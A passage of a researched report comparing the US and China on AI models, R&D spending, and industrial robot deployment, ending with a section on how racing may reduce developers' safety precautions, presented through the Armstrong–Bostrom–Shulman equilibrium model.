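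Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. He sees them as competing instead in efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI. To improve efficiency, Chinese developers build models that activate only part of their network for each piece of text, and they store the models' numbers less precisely to save memory. To win users, many release their models' weights for anyone to download. Airbnb's customer service software, for instance, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model. The physical uses include delivery drones, driverless cars and factory robots.

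It is hard to tell how much of this is choice. Chan says Chinese companies pursue efficiency "largely out of necessity", because they lack chips and capital. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem but chip bans were. DeepSeek, however, is backed by a successful hedge fund, and few Chinese start-ups are. A developer that cannot buy enough chips will try to use them efficiently, whatever it hopes to build. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about achieving AGI, and Tencent's sixfold increase in capital spending suggests that Chinese companies will also compete on scale when they can.

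The American side is also less focused on AGI than talk of an AGI race implies. Waymo and Tesla are among the leaders in driverless cars, and most cloud spending supports products that businesses already use. Fitzgerald, who tracks how often the big companies mention superintelligence when they report results, counted no mentions by Amazon or Google in the third quarter of 2026. The two countries are probably in overlapping contests, with the Chinese government putting more weight on applications and a few American laboratories putting more on general capability.

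### Ding's case for diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that the contest to invent the best technology is the wrong one to watch. He studies how industrial revolutions changed the balance of power, and thinks the larger gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, which improve work in almost every industry but take decades to spread. The usual account is that a country rises by dominating new industries and collecting the profits before others catch up.

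In this theory, the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the most. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in important fields of science and in the chemical industry, but the United States adopted machine-based manufacturing more broadly and pulled ahead in productivity. In the late twentieth century Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, but American businesses used computers more widely. Ding attributes these differences largely to education. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to local uses, as well as a few brilliant inventors.

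This seems to favour the Chinese strategy that Chan describes, but Ding has argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it. A government can make adoption a priority without having the skills and institutions to achieve it. CSIS also points to China's relatively low use of cloud computing, which makes it harder to install and update AI across many businesses.

Estimates differ on whether China or the United States is ahead in AI adoption. In a 2024 survey by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations said they were using generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones. A McKinsey survey published in March 2025 found almost no difference between Greater China and North America. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 per cent in China. The surveys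 cover organisations while Microsoft's estimate covers individuals, and a company can report using AI when only a few of its employees do.

Ding's theory rests on only three industrial revolutions, and AI may break the pattern. AI already helps write the software for new AI, whereas electricity did not help engineers invent better electricity. If that feedback becomes strong enough, being first could matter more than it did in the past. But a country could build the best model and still gain less from AI than its rival if the feedback stays weak.

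### What the spending has bought

American companies' spending has given them a lead in AI models that is usually measured in months. In January 2026 Ostrovsky reported the research group Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese language models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months. In April Chan put the gap at "several months or more", with American models clearly ahead in mathematics, coding and long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

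The best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. The figure is based on visitors' votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), whose scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players has a meaning. The top scores were then about 1,500, so 2.7 per cent is roughly 40 points, and visitors would prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 contests. This is a small advantage, but the votes measure only which answers people prefer. The difference in ability may be much larger on a task such as a week of programming.

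The gap in compute is wider but harder to measure. American data centres now contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips each. Chinese companies rely on both imported and domestic chips, and domestic ones made up 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Forecasts of Chinese production differ widely. A report by the Center for a New American Security, which Ostrovsky cites, implied that Chinese manufacturers would make fewer than 445,000 AI chips in 2026. Chan cites plans by Huawei to make 750,000 and by Cambricon to make 500,000. The forecasts may count chips differently, and companies often miss their targets. Chan also expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's in speed and memory.

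American companies have seven times the capital spending of their Chinese rivals but a lead of only a few months. One reason is that following costs less than leading, since Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the outputs of American models. Another is that American companies use much of their equipment to serve customers, which earns money without improving a model's test scores. By early 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at about $19 billion, according to figures in the Stanford HAI report. The figure for Z.ai, a Chinese developer of language models, was $53 million.

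## Which country spends more on research and development?

In 2024, China spent more on research and development than the United States for the first time. China's gross domestic expenditure on R&D (GERD) was $1.028 trillion and the United States' was $1.009 trillion, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). GERD is the broadest measure of a country's research effort. It covers all the R&D carried out there in a year, in AI and every other field, whoever pays for it.

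China's lead over the United States in R&D spending is less than 2 per cent, and it depends on how statisticians convert yuan into dollars. On another common conversion, China spends half as much as the United States, and China's own statisticians still rank their country second. China's share of the world's R&D spending rose from 5 per cent in 2000 to 30 per cent in 2024, while the American share fell from 39 to 29 per cent.

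### One sum in yuan, three answers in dollars

China spent 3,632.68 billion yuan on R&D in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025). The simplest way to compare this with American spending is to convert it at the market exchange rate, about 7.2 yuan to the dollar. But many things, including an engineer's time, cost less in China than that rate implies, so statisticians also use purchasing power parity (PPP), a conversion rate based on what money buys in each country.

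| Conversion | Yuan per dollar | China's R&D in 2024 | Share of the US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPP for 2024 | About 3.53 | $1,028 billion | 102% |
| PPP for 2020 | 4 | $908 billion | 90% |
| Market rate in 2024 | About 7.2 | $505 billion | 50% |

Each dollar figure is 3,632.68 billion yuan divided by the rate. At 3.60 yuan to the dollar the two countries would spend the same amount, so a change of 2 per cent in the PPP estimate would remove China's lead. At 4 yuan, the OECD (2026), the organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles the international figures, puts China's spending at 90 to 95 per cent of US spending, slightly higher than the result here. It also gives the market rate as 6 yuan, which must be a slip, because its own figure of 50 per cent implies a rate of about 7.2.

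The OECD generally prefers PPP because market exchange rates are volatile. Xinhua, China's state news agency, converted the country's R&D spending to $506 billion for 2024 (*China's R&D spending reports steady growth in 2024*, 2025) and $584.5 billion for 2025 (*China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025*, 2026). Nearly half of this 15 per cent rise in dollars came from a stronger yuan.

PPP conversion is also imperfect, because statisticians calculate the rate for GDP as a whole, from the prices of everything from food to buildings. The OECD warns that no PPP rate exists specifically for R&D. A laboratory pays its staff local salaries, but it may buy its microscopes and chips abroad at world prices. If a fifth of China's R&D money goes on equipment at world prices, converted at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, and the rest buys local goods and labour, converted at 3.53, China's total drops to about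 $923 billion, or 91 per cent of the American total. This example probably overcorrects, because the PPP rate for GDP already includes some imported machinery.

The error could also be in the other direction if researchers in China cost unusually little to employ. Long (2026), in *Tracking R&D Leadership*, estimates that the money that supports one R&D worker at an American company supports 2.3 at a Chinese one. That implies a rate of about 3.1 yuan to the dollar, which would put China further ahead. However, the estimate treats all workers as equally productive, and Long's employer, the think tank ITIF, campaigns for larger American tax credits for research.

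At purchasing power parity (PPP), China and the United States spend roughly the same on research and development, and the data cannot show which spends more. Market exchange rates are a better guide to how much foreign equipment China could buy with its research budget, and at those rates China spends far less than the United States.

### The latest figures

The OECD's estimates from March 2026 are still the latest for comparing the two countries. The OECD originally planned to publish revised estimates on 30 September 2026, but a later version of its announcement omits that date and lists the next update for 31 March 2027. That update will include the first official data for 2025.

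China's R&D spending rose by 8.2 per cent in 2025 to 3,928.82 billion yuan, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026). Liu's *2025年全国共投入研究与试验发展经费突破3.9万亿 保持稳定增长趋势* (2026) reports that Luo Qiushi, a statistician at the bureau, said China ranked second to the United States and spent 3.4 times as much as Germany. Luo was evidently using market exchange rates, because at PPP China's 2024 total was already 5.3 times Germany's.

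American groups that want more money for research have preferred the PPP conversion. Hourihan, who lobbies for the Association of American Universities, announced in *It's Official* that China had passed the United States. The announcement came in the week the White House was expected to propose new cuts to science, and Hourihan hoped it might move Congress. The PPP figure is legitimate to quote, but it is also the one that makes China look strongest, as the Air Force's missile estimates did for the Soviet Union in 1960.

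### Spending as a share of the economy

R&D intensity is gross domestic expenditure on R&D divided by GDP. Both figures are in the same currency, so no conversion is needed. The United States leads on this measure, with 3.4 per cent in 2024 against China's 2.7 per cent. China's figure rose to 2.80 per cent in 2025, which put it above the OECD average for the first time but only twelfth in the world. If China had matched the US share in 2024, its total spending at purchasing power parity would have been about $1.3 trillion.

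According to ITIF, China's total R&D spending has grown by over 12 per cent a year after inflation since 2004, more than three times the American rate. At that pace, spending grows nearly tenfold in twenty years. Hourihan puts China's growth at over 14 per cent a year, "more than double" the American rate, apparently without adjusting for inflation.

The gap between American and Chinese R&D growth is wider after adjusting for inflation. American spending grew by about 8.5 per cent a year in cash terms between 2020 and 2024, compared with 10 per cent a year in China between 2020 and 2025. After inflation, the American rate was only 3.9 per cent, and Chinese prices rose much less over the period.

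### Who does the research, and what kind

Companies do about 77 per cent of the R&D in both the United States and China. American universities do another 11 per cent and the federal government 8 per cent. In China, government research institutes do more (11.6 per cent) than universities (8.7 per cent).

Companies account for similar shares of R&D in both countries, but their ownership differs. Companies run directly by China's central government spent 1.1 trillion yuan on R&D in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs keep R&D spending above 1 trillion yuan* (2026). That is more than a third of all Chinese company R&D, if both figures are based on the same definition, and it excludes companies owned by provinces and cities.

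Sources of funding are harder to compare. In the United States, companies fund 75 per cent of R&D and the federal government funds 19 per cent. China's annual communiqué breaks down total R&D spending by who does the work rather than by who pays for it. It separately lists government spending on science and technology, which was 1,318 billion yuan in 2025, two thirds of it from local governments, but this category may include more than R&D.

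The two countries also divide their spending differently among types of research. Basic research seeks new knowledge without a particular use in mind, applied research has a practical aim, and experimental development turns existing knowledge into new products and processes. The table converts Chinese spending at the 2024 PPP rate and takes American spending from the US government's own count, which is slightly lower than the OECD's.

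| Type of R&D, 2024 | United States | China | Share of US total | Share of Chinese total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $145 billion | $71 billion | 15% | 7% |
| Applied research | $180 billion | $122 billion | 18% | 12% |
| Experimental development | $668 billion | $835 billion | 67% | 81% |

China's lead at purchasing power parity (PPP) comes entirely from development. Even at PPP, the conversion most favourable to China, it spends half as much as the United States on basic research. Both countries rely on organisations to classify their own work, so the boundaries between categories are rough, but a twofold difference is too large for classification to explain.

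China is trying to close this gap. Its spending on basic research rose by 13.3 per cent in 2025, and Liu reports that basic research at centrally run institutes and universities rose by 18.5 per cent. American spending on basic research grew by 4.8 per cent in the latest year available. If China kept growing at 13.3 per cent and the United States at 4.8 per cent, China would catch up in about nine years, measured at PPP.

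### Government budgets turn towards defence

American companies can increase development spending without federal money, but basic research depends more on it. The federal government paid for 40 per cent of American basic research in 2024, down from 58 per cent in 2000.

Federal budgets for R&D are now shrinking or shifting towards defence. Among the nine countries that had reported their 2025 budgets to the OECD by March 2026, total government funding for R&D fell by over 5 per cent after inflation, and American funding fell by 7.9 per cent. Hourihan writes that Congress mostly rejected the White House's proposed science cuts for the 2026 financial year. For 2027 the president asked for nearly 80 per cent more for defence R&D and 4 per cent less for all other R&D. ITIF points out that much of the defence increase would go to development and late-stage testing, while the Defense Department's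 basic research would lose 9 per cent of its funding and its applied research 15 per cent.

The shift towards defence extends beyond the United States. In 2024 defence R&D budgets grew by 11.5 per cent in the European Union and 17.9 per cent in Japan, after inflation. According to the OECD (2025), defence R&D budgets across the OECD had already grown by 16.1 per cent in 2023, but energy and environmental research budgets grew even faster that year. They then fell by 8 per cent in 2024.

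### Papers and patents

Two countries that spend the same amount on research may get very different results. Chinese researchers wrote 31 per cent of the world's 3.5 million science and engineering articles in 2024, and American researchers wrote 12 per cent. According to the National Science Board, China overtook the United States in 2017. The board also warns against relying on article counts, because universities reward publication differently and "paper mills" sell authorship of fraudulent articles.

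Citations give some idea of which articles other researchers found useful. In 2022, 1.7 per cent of articles with American authors were among the most cited 1 per cent in their field, compared with 1.3 per cent of articles with Chinese authors. The American rate was higher in computer science, physics and medicine, while the two countries' rates were similar in engineering and chemistry.

Down To Earth, however, reports that China ranked first in most-cited papers by 2022. Both statements can be true, because the average American article is still more likely to be highly cited, while China produces more highly cited articles in total. Applying the 2022 rates to the number of articles in 2024 gives roughly 14,000 highly cited Chinese articles and 7,000 American ones.

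Patents show a similar pattern in the technologies that both governments consider strategic. The National Science Board counts each invention once, when any country first grants it a patent. Its citation index sets the world average at 1, so a score of 1.73 means that 1.73 per cent of a country's patents are among the most cited 1 per cent.

| Technology | Patented inventions from China, 2024 | US citation index, 2021 patents | Chinese citation index, 2021 patents |
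|---|---|---|---|
| AI | About 83,000 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Biotechnology | About 57,000 | 3.07 | 1.18 |
| Semiconductors | About 21,000 | Higher than China's | Lower than the US's |
| Quantum technology | About 4,000 | 1.84 | 1.27 |

China's inventors received three quarters of the world's AI patents in 2024, and three times as many semiconductor patents as South Korea's or Japan's. The National Science Board calls these patents "international", but its count includes inventions patented only in China and does not separate them from inventions patented in several countries. Inventors have to pay for protection in each country, so those who seek it in several usually expect the invention to be worth something abroad.

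The United States leads on the citation index in all four technologies, most of all in biotechnology. But its score fell in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology between 2010 and 2021, so its lead in quality is shrinking in those three. The index cannot show what has happened since the release of ChatGPT, because citations take years to build up and its newest patents date from 2021.

### The missing number for AI

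American companies spent $65 billion on AI research and development in 2023, about 9 per cent of all their R&D. Firms in the information industry, which includes software publishers, did 60 per cent of it and manufacturers 26 per cent. The $65 billion overlaps with the $302 billion that companies spent on software R&D, since one project can count as both. It also differs from private investment in AI companies, much of which pays for computing equipment and running costs.

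China publishes no comparable figure. Its annual communiqué does not separate AI from other research, and the National Science Board's international comparison by industry has no Chinese data for information and communication services, the industry that does most American AI research. The comparison does cover computer and electronics manufacturing, where Chinese companies spent $117 billion on R&D in 2022, adjusted for purchasing power, more than companies from any other country.

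The nearest substitute comes from company accounts. According to Long, large American software and computer services companies spent $302 billion on R&D worldwide in 2024, while Chinese ones spent $36 billion (the match between the American total and the official software figure is a coincidence). The ratio is about 8 to 1 at market rates, or between 3 and 4 to 1 after Long's adjustment for cheaper Chinese researchers. AI is only part of this spending, and the data count all of a company's research in the country where it has its headquarters. Even so, with a gap this large, China probably isn't as close to the US in AI R&D as it is in total R&D.

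### Rivalry or a growing economy?

A country with a fast-growing economy would spend more on research even without a rival, but commentators often read China's rise in R&D spending as a response to the United States. Kim (2026), in *中, R&D 투자 800조원 육박…GDP 비중 첫 OECD 평균 웃돌아*, reports that experts link the rise to the government's pursuit of self-reliance as the technology contest intensifies, and that they expect it to continue.

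ITIF's figures show roughly how much of the growth in China's R&D spending came from a growing economy and how much from spending a larger share of income on research. Since 2004, R&D spending has grown by about 12 per cent a year and R&D intensity, its share of GDP, by 4.1 per cent a year. The remaining growth of nearly 8 per cent a year matches the growth of the economy. Over twenty years, growth of 12 per cent a year multiplies spending by about 9.6, while economic growth alone would have multiplied it by about 4.3. A little under 40 per cent of the increase would therefore have happened even if China had kept spending the same share of its income on research. Rivalry could have affected the rest directly, though the split is approximate because research also helps an economy grow.

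Other countries have raised the share of GDP they spend on R&D without competing for world leadership. South Korea spends 5.1 per cent, nearly twice China's share, and Taiwan spends 4.1 per cent. Both have large electronics industries, which do 49 per cent of company R&D in South Korea and 79 per cent in Taiwan. China has built the same kind of industry, so its rising share looks like an ordinary result of moving from simple to advanced manufacturing. The comparison is imperfect, since South Korea and Taiwan each have a hostile neighbour and their own reasons to value technology.

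Japan and the European Union show that wealth alone does not keep R&D rising. Japan's R&D intensity, 3.6 per cent, is higher than that of the United States or China, yet its share of world R&D has fallen to 7 per cent. The EU's intensity has stayed at 2.1 per cent since 2020, and its total R&D spending fell from 70 to 60 per cent of the American total between 2014 and 2024 at PPP. Government funding does not fully explain the EU's relative decline, because European governments' R&D budgets grew by 60.5 per cent between 2015 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, according to Fabbri (2026). Companies do most of the research in rich countries, and the EU has few software and electronics companies on the American or Chinese scale.

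The timing of China's rise in R&D intensity gives some support to the rivalry explanation. Intensity rose from 1.91 per cent in 2012 (Gu, *从0.44个百分点看科技创新“加速度*) to 2.36 per cent in 2020 (Science and Technology Daily, *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced*, 2026). It rose by almost as much again in the next five years, as American restrictions tightened. Yet growth in R&D spending was slowing, to 8.9 per cent in 2024 and 8.2 per cent in 2025, and intensity climbed faster mainly because the economy was slowing even more. R&D spending still grew twice as fast as the economy, which may reflect a political decision, but government spending on science and technology grew by just 4.4 per cent in 2025, so companies accounted for most of the increase.

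Rivalry may have changed what China researches as well as how much. R&D spending in high-technology manufacturing grew by 9.9 per cent in 2025, somewhat faster than total R&D spending. The surge in basic research at central institutions fits the government's stated aim of self-reliance.

It may also have changed whom Chinese scientists work with. The share of Chinese articles with a foreign co-author fell from 22 per cent in 2018 to 16 per cent in 2024, and China is the only leading producer of research where this share is lower than in 2018. Political barriers could explain the fall, but so could the growing number of capable partners in China. American scientists still collaborate with China more than with any other foreign country. Between 2002 and 2024, researchers in the two countries wrote nearly 27,000 articles together on semiconductors, more than any other pair of countries.

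## Which country deploys more robots, and why?

China has far more industrial robots than the United States, but the United States has more per manufacturing worker. Most comparisons of automation between countries rely on counts from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total, and the United States installed almost 38,500.

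In 2024 and 2025, the IFR's figures also put China well ahead of the United States in robots per worker. In April 2026, the IFR cut its figure for China by more than two-thirds because it had divided the number of robots by too few workers. China no longer looks unusually automated for the size of its industry, so there is less need to cite subsidies or rivalry with the United States to explain how many robots it uses.

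### Robots installed and robots in use

*World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) put the number of industrial robots in use worldwide at 4,663,773 in 2024, with 43.5 per cent in China and 8.4 per cent in the United States. The world total reached 5 million in 2025. In these counts, an industrial robot is a machine that people can reprogramme for different tasks and that moves along at least three axes. Most are mechanical arms that weld, lift or assemble.

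| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 |
| Share of world installations, 2025 | 59% | 6% |
| Robots in use, 2024 | About 2.03 million | About 392,000 |
| Robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2025 | 193 | 323 |
| Robots installed per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2025 | About 29 | About 30 |

China installed nine times as many robots as the United States but had nearly ten times as many workers, so the two countries installed robots at almost the same rate per worker. These rates are calculated from IFR's figures, whose 2024 data imply workforces of about 122 million people in China and 12.8 million in the United States.

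The number of robots per worker is still growing faster in China. The United States added 30 robots to 307, an increase of about a tenth, while China added 29 to 166, an increase of more than a sixth. American factories also have more old robots to retire. If both countries kept growing at the latest year's rates, China would pass the United States in about five years.

Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025. Their share of the home market fell from 57 to 55 per cent because their installations grew by 15 per cent while those by foreign suppliers grew by 27 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

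China's official figures count robots produced rather than installed, and are much higher. SCMP's *Chinese factories keep robot roll out despite global decline* cites a National Bureau of Statistics figure of nearly 370,000 industrial robots produced in the first half of 2025, more than IFR counted as installed in the whole year. Production includes exports and unsold stock, and the bureau may also define a robot more broadly. Comparing Chinese production with American installations would therefore exaggerate the gap.

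### Why IFR revised China's robot density

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) has published four very different figures for China in two years.

| Published | Year measured | China's density | China's world rank | World average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2023 | 470 | 3rd | 162 |
| September 2025 | 2024 | 567 | 3rd | 177 |
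| April 2026 | 2024 | 166 | 22nd | 132 |
| November 2026 | 2025 | 193 | 19th | 152 |

When it announced the third place, IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) described density as a barometer of automation. The April 2026 release, IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, attributes the new Chinese figure to "updated labor market data" from China's National Bureau of Statistics. It doesn't name the old data or the new, but the arithmetic makes both fairly easy to identify:

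workers = robots in use ÷ density × 10,000

1. China had 43.5 per cent of 4,663,773 robots in 2024, or about 2.03 million.
2. A density of 567 implies 35.8 million manufacturing workers.
3. A density of 166 implies 122 million.

The blogger ameliakmichael identified the likely error in *China's Robot Density is Overstated* before IFR corrected it. The manufacturing workforce implied by the old density almost exactly matches the 35.778 million employees that a Chinese statistical yearbook lists in "urban non-private units" for 2023. That category excludes private companies and rural ones, and dates from when the state employed almost everyone in industry.

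The workforce implied by IFR's revised robot density also closely matches an official count. IFR said that density rose by 17 per cent in 2024, so its revised figure for 2023 must be about 142 robots per 10,000 workers. China's 2023 economic census counted 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people, or 123 million in total. Dividing China's 1.76 million robots in 2023 by that total gives 143 per 10,000. IFR therefore seems to have added the self-employed as well as workers at private companies.

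Few self-employed people would buy an industrial robot, so there is a case for leaving them out of the workforce count. China's density for 2024 would then be just under 200, still far below the American 307. ameliakmichael left them out and got 167 for 2023. This is close to IFR's 166 partly by luck, since the two numbers refer to different years and workforces.

IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026), which gives robot densities for 2025, still uses the larger workforce figure. China's density rose by 147 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026). This implies a density of only about 78 in 2020.

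IFR may have revised its workforce data for other countries too. South Korea's robot density, the highest in the world, fell from 1,220 to 1,066 in a year when the country installed 30,000 robots. The world average rose by 15 per cent, more than the averages for Asia, North America or the European Union. It is therefore safer to compare countries within one report than across reports.

### The reaction in the United States

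The old robot density figure wrongly put China ahead of the United States, much as the missile gap claim had wrongly put the Soviet Union ahead. IFR, though, appears to have simply used the wrong statistical table.

*IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) includes industry reactions. Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International welcomed the correction but said people would have to "rethink how we see China as a robot power". Jeff Burnstein, president of the American trade group A3, said China was still likely to advance quickly at its present pace.

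A3 represents companies that sell and use robots. According to IFR, it has asked Congress for a national robotics strategy, with a federal robotics office, tax incentives and a requirement that the government buy American robots. After the revision, A3's executive vice president, Alex Shikany, argued for the strategy by pointing to the gap between the United States and the world's most automated economies, which no longer include China. A3's case for public support evidently did not depend on the Chinese figure.

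### What Chinese factories make, and what workers cost

China's robot installations are less surprising after adjusting for the number of workers, since it installed about as many per worker as the United States. That is still more than one would normally expect, because China's wages are lower and robots save more money where wages are high.

Part of the explanation is what Chinese factories make. Electronics and car production suit robots well, because they involve large numbers of identical parts.

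| Industry | Installed in China, 2025 | Installed in the United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics and electrical goods | 96,400 | About 3,000 |
| Cars | 78,900 | 13,500 |
| Metal and machinery | 78,700 | About 3,000 |

China's electronics industry installed about 32 times as many robots as America's, and its car industry installed six times as many. The American figures are preliminary, but revisions are unlikely to close such large gaps. Most of the growth in China's installations in 2025 came from outside electronics. Installations rose 38 per cent in car factories and 44 per cent in metal and machinery, compared with 16 per cent in electronics.

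Labour costs are also pushing companies towards robots. IntelliNews' *China increasing its lead in robot technology use* lists rising wages and a shrinking population among the causes, along with state policy. China's population fell by 1.39 million in 2024, its third consecutive annual decline, according to The Star's *As China’s population falls, 300,000-strong robot army keeps factories humming* (2025). That is only about 0.1% of the population, too little to explain a boom by itself. But employers planning a factory for the next fifteen years may still take the trend seriously, and ageing removes experienced workers faster than the total population falls.

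Subsidies and higher wages both shorten the time a robot takes to pay for itself. Suppose a robot costs 200,000 yuan to buy and install and replaces one worker who costs 100,000 yuan a year. It pays for itself in two years. A 20 per cent subsidy cuts that to 1.6 years, and so does a 25 per cent rise in the worker's pay. In a country where wages have been rising for decades, a company that claimed a subsidy might soon have bought the robot anyway.

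### Did industrial policy do it?

In May 2015, China's State Council issued Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that named robots and advanced machine tools as one of ten priority industries. IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits China's success to the national robotics strategy that began around then. IFR's robot counts don't test that claim, and the federation is not a neutral judge of it, because robot makers would gain if other governments copied the strategy. IFR represents more than 3,000 organisations, including robot makers, and Heffner is an executive at Teradyne Robotics (Popa 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*).

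China had already become the world's largest market for industrial robots in 2013, which counts against a strong version of the claim. As with AI, the national plan backed something companies had begun.

China set separate targets for making robots and for using them, with different results. A technical roadmap that accompanied Made in China 2025 called for Chinese brands to supply 50 per cent of the home market by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. By IFR's count, their share was 55 per cent in 2025 and falling. The government also aimed to double robot density between 2020 and 2025, and China exceeded that goal, according to the revised figures. This doesn't show that the target caused the growth, because officials may have chosen one that the market was likely to reach anyway.

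Changes within single industries are hard to attribute to a national strategy. Robot installations in Chinese food and drink factories rose by 86 per cent in 2024 and fell by 37 per cent in 2025, while those in textiles fell by 92 per cent. The strategy was much the same in both years. Local grants may have changed, but orders and profits in each industry are a simpler explanation.

Research has found little evidence that Chinese subsidies made companies more productive. In *Picking Winners?* (2022), Branstetter, Li and Ren studied the direct subsidies that companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges received between 2007 and 2018. Less productive companies tended to get more money, and their productivity then grew more slowly. Even subsidies for upgrading equipment, the category most relevant to robots, did not raise productivity growth.

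Branstetter and Li (2022) studied the plan itself in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* Listed companies that took part received more innovation subsidies, but there was little sign that their productivity, research spending, patents or profits rose as a result. Some benefits may take longer to appear than the study allowed, listed companies are larger than most, and neither study counts robots. Subsidies could have put more robots into factories without making those factories more productive, which would be a poor return on public money but would still raise China's installation figures.

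### Where rivalry comes in

Rivalry with the United States is easier to see in China's plans for the next generation of robots than in robot purchases so far. According to IFR's *China makes AI powered robots core of national strategy*, thousands of regional and industry plans must now follow the 15th Five-Year Plan, which emphasizes self-reliance and embodied AI. As with the 2017 AI plan, a strategy aimed partly at the United States may work mainly by getting Chinese cities to compete with each other.

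Factory managers, however, seem to choose robots to suit the production line rather than for patriotic reasons. For the most demanding work, they often still buy a Japanese or European brand. Foreign suppliers gained market share in 2025, ten years into the policy, which would have been unlikely if self-reliance guided managers' purchases.

Rivalry with China may indirectly raise demand for robots in the United States. IFR expects trade and industrial policy to move some production into high-wage countries, where new factories need more automation to cover their costs. A tariff on Chinese goods could therefore increase American robot sales even without a robotics policy. American installations grew by 12 per cent in 2025, but the fastest growth IFR reported was 30 per cent in the food industry, which has little to do with competition against China.

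### How far factory robots depend on AI

Most factory robots can work without the kind of AI that runs chatbots. An engineer programmes the path of a welding arm, and the arm repeats it thousands of times on identical parts. AI becomes useful when the parts vary, for example when a robot must recognise and pick up objects jumbled in a bin. IFR lists AI, machine vision and better sensors among the advances that let robots do more, along with easier programming, which lowers the cost of installing them.

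IFR's installation figures do not separate robots that use AI from those that don't. But the federation says Chinese policy is now shifting from "traditional industrial automation" to robots that incorporate AI, which suggests that most of the 2 million robots already at work in China are traditional. They are therefore much better evidence of China's manufacturing strength than of its position in AI.

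### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots, which have arms, a head and usually legs, depend on AI much more than industrial robots do, because their makers want them to handle unfamiliar objects and places. They are still rare. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, roughly 2 per cent of the number of industrial robots installed that year. Two Chinese companies shipped far more than any others: AgiBot shipped about 5,200 and Unitree about 4,200.

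Announcements give a very different impression from shipments. In early 2025 Elon Musk said Tesla hoped to build about 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids that year, but Omdia estimated that it shipped about 150. Tesla keeps robots for its own use, so shipments may understate what it built, but not by enough to make the target look realistic. China does lead in shipments, but that lead is weaker evidence of useful work, since laboratories, schools and entertainers buy many of the machines, and a shipped robot may never join a production line.

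Song Bin, an executive at the Chinese robot maker Rokae, said in 环球网's *新安装量达35.4万台，中国保持全球最大工业机器人市场的地位* (2026) that robots that somersault and dance attract more attention, but factories need machines that keep working at a set pace and are easy to maintain. Rokae's robot arm has a certified average of 80,000 hours between failures, or about nine years of continuous running.

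## Does racing make developers and governments take less care?

A race can affect how carefully people develop a technology as well as how much they spend on it. A developer that skips some tests of an AI system may finish sooner. If a failure would harm people everywhere, the developer gets all the benefit of the time saved but bears only part of the added risk. In most formal models of this trade-off, racing makes developers less careful. The models differ on when a race is most dangerous and whether knowing a rival's progress helps.

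Evidence about real governments and companies is harder to interpret. China softened its rules on generative AI in 2023, when its leaders felt behind, but its weak economy may also have been a reason. American politicians and companies cite China when they argue against AI rules, though many of them would have had other reasons to oppose those rules.

### A model of the trade-off

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race to build the first very powerful AI. It works as follows:

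1. Chance gives each of n teams a capability, c, between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

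The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team can gain at most 1 point by dropping every precaution. That rarely changes the winner when µ is 10, but it nearly always can change the winner when µ is 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

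**Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

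s = µ ÷ (e × n)

**Each team knows only its own capability, x.** Stronger teams can afford more caution:

s = x ÷ (en − e + 1)

**Every team knows every capability.** Only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, now matters:

s = Δ ÷ e

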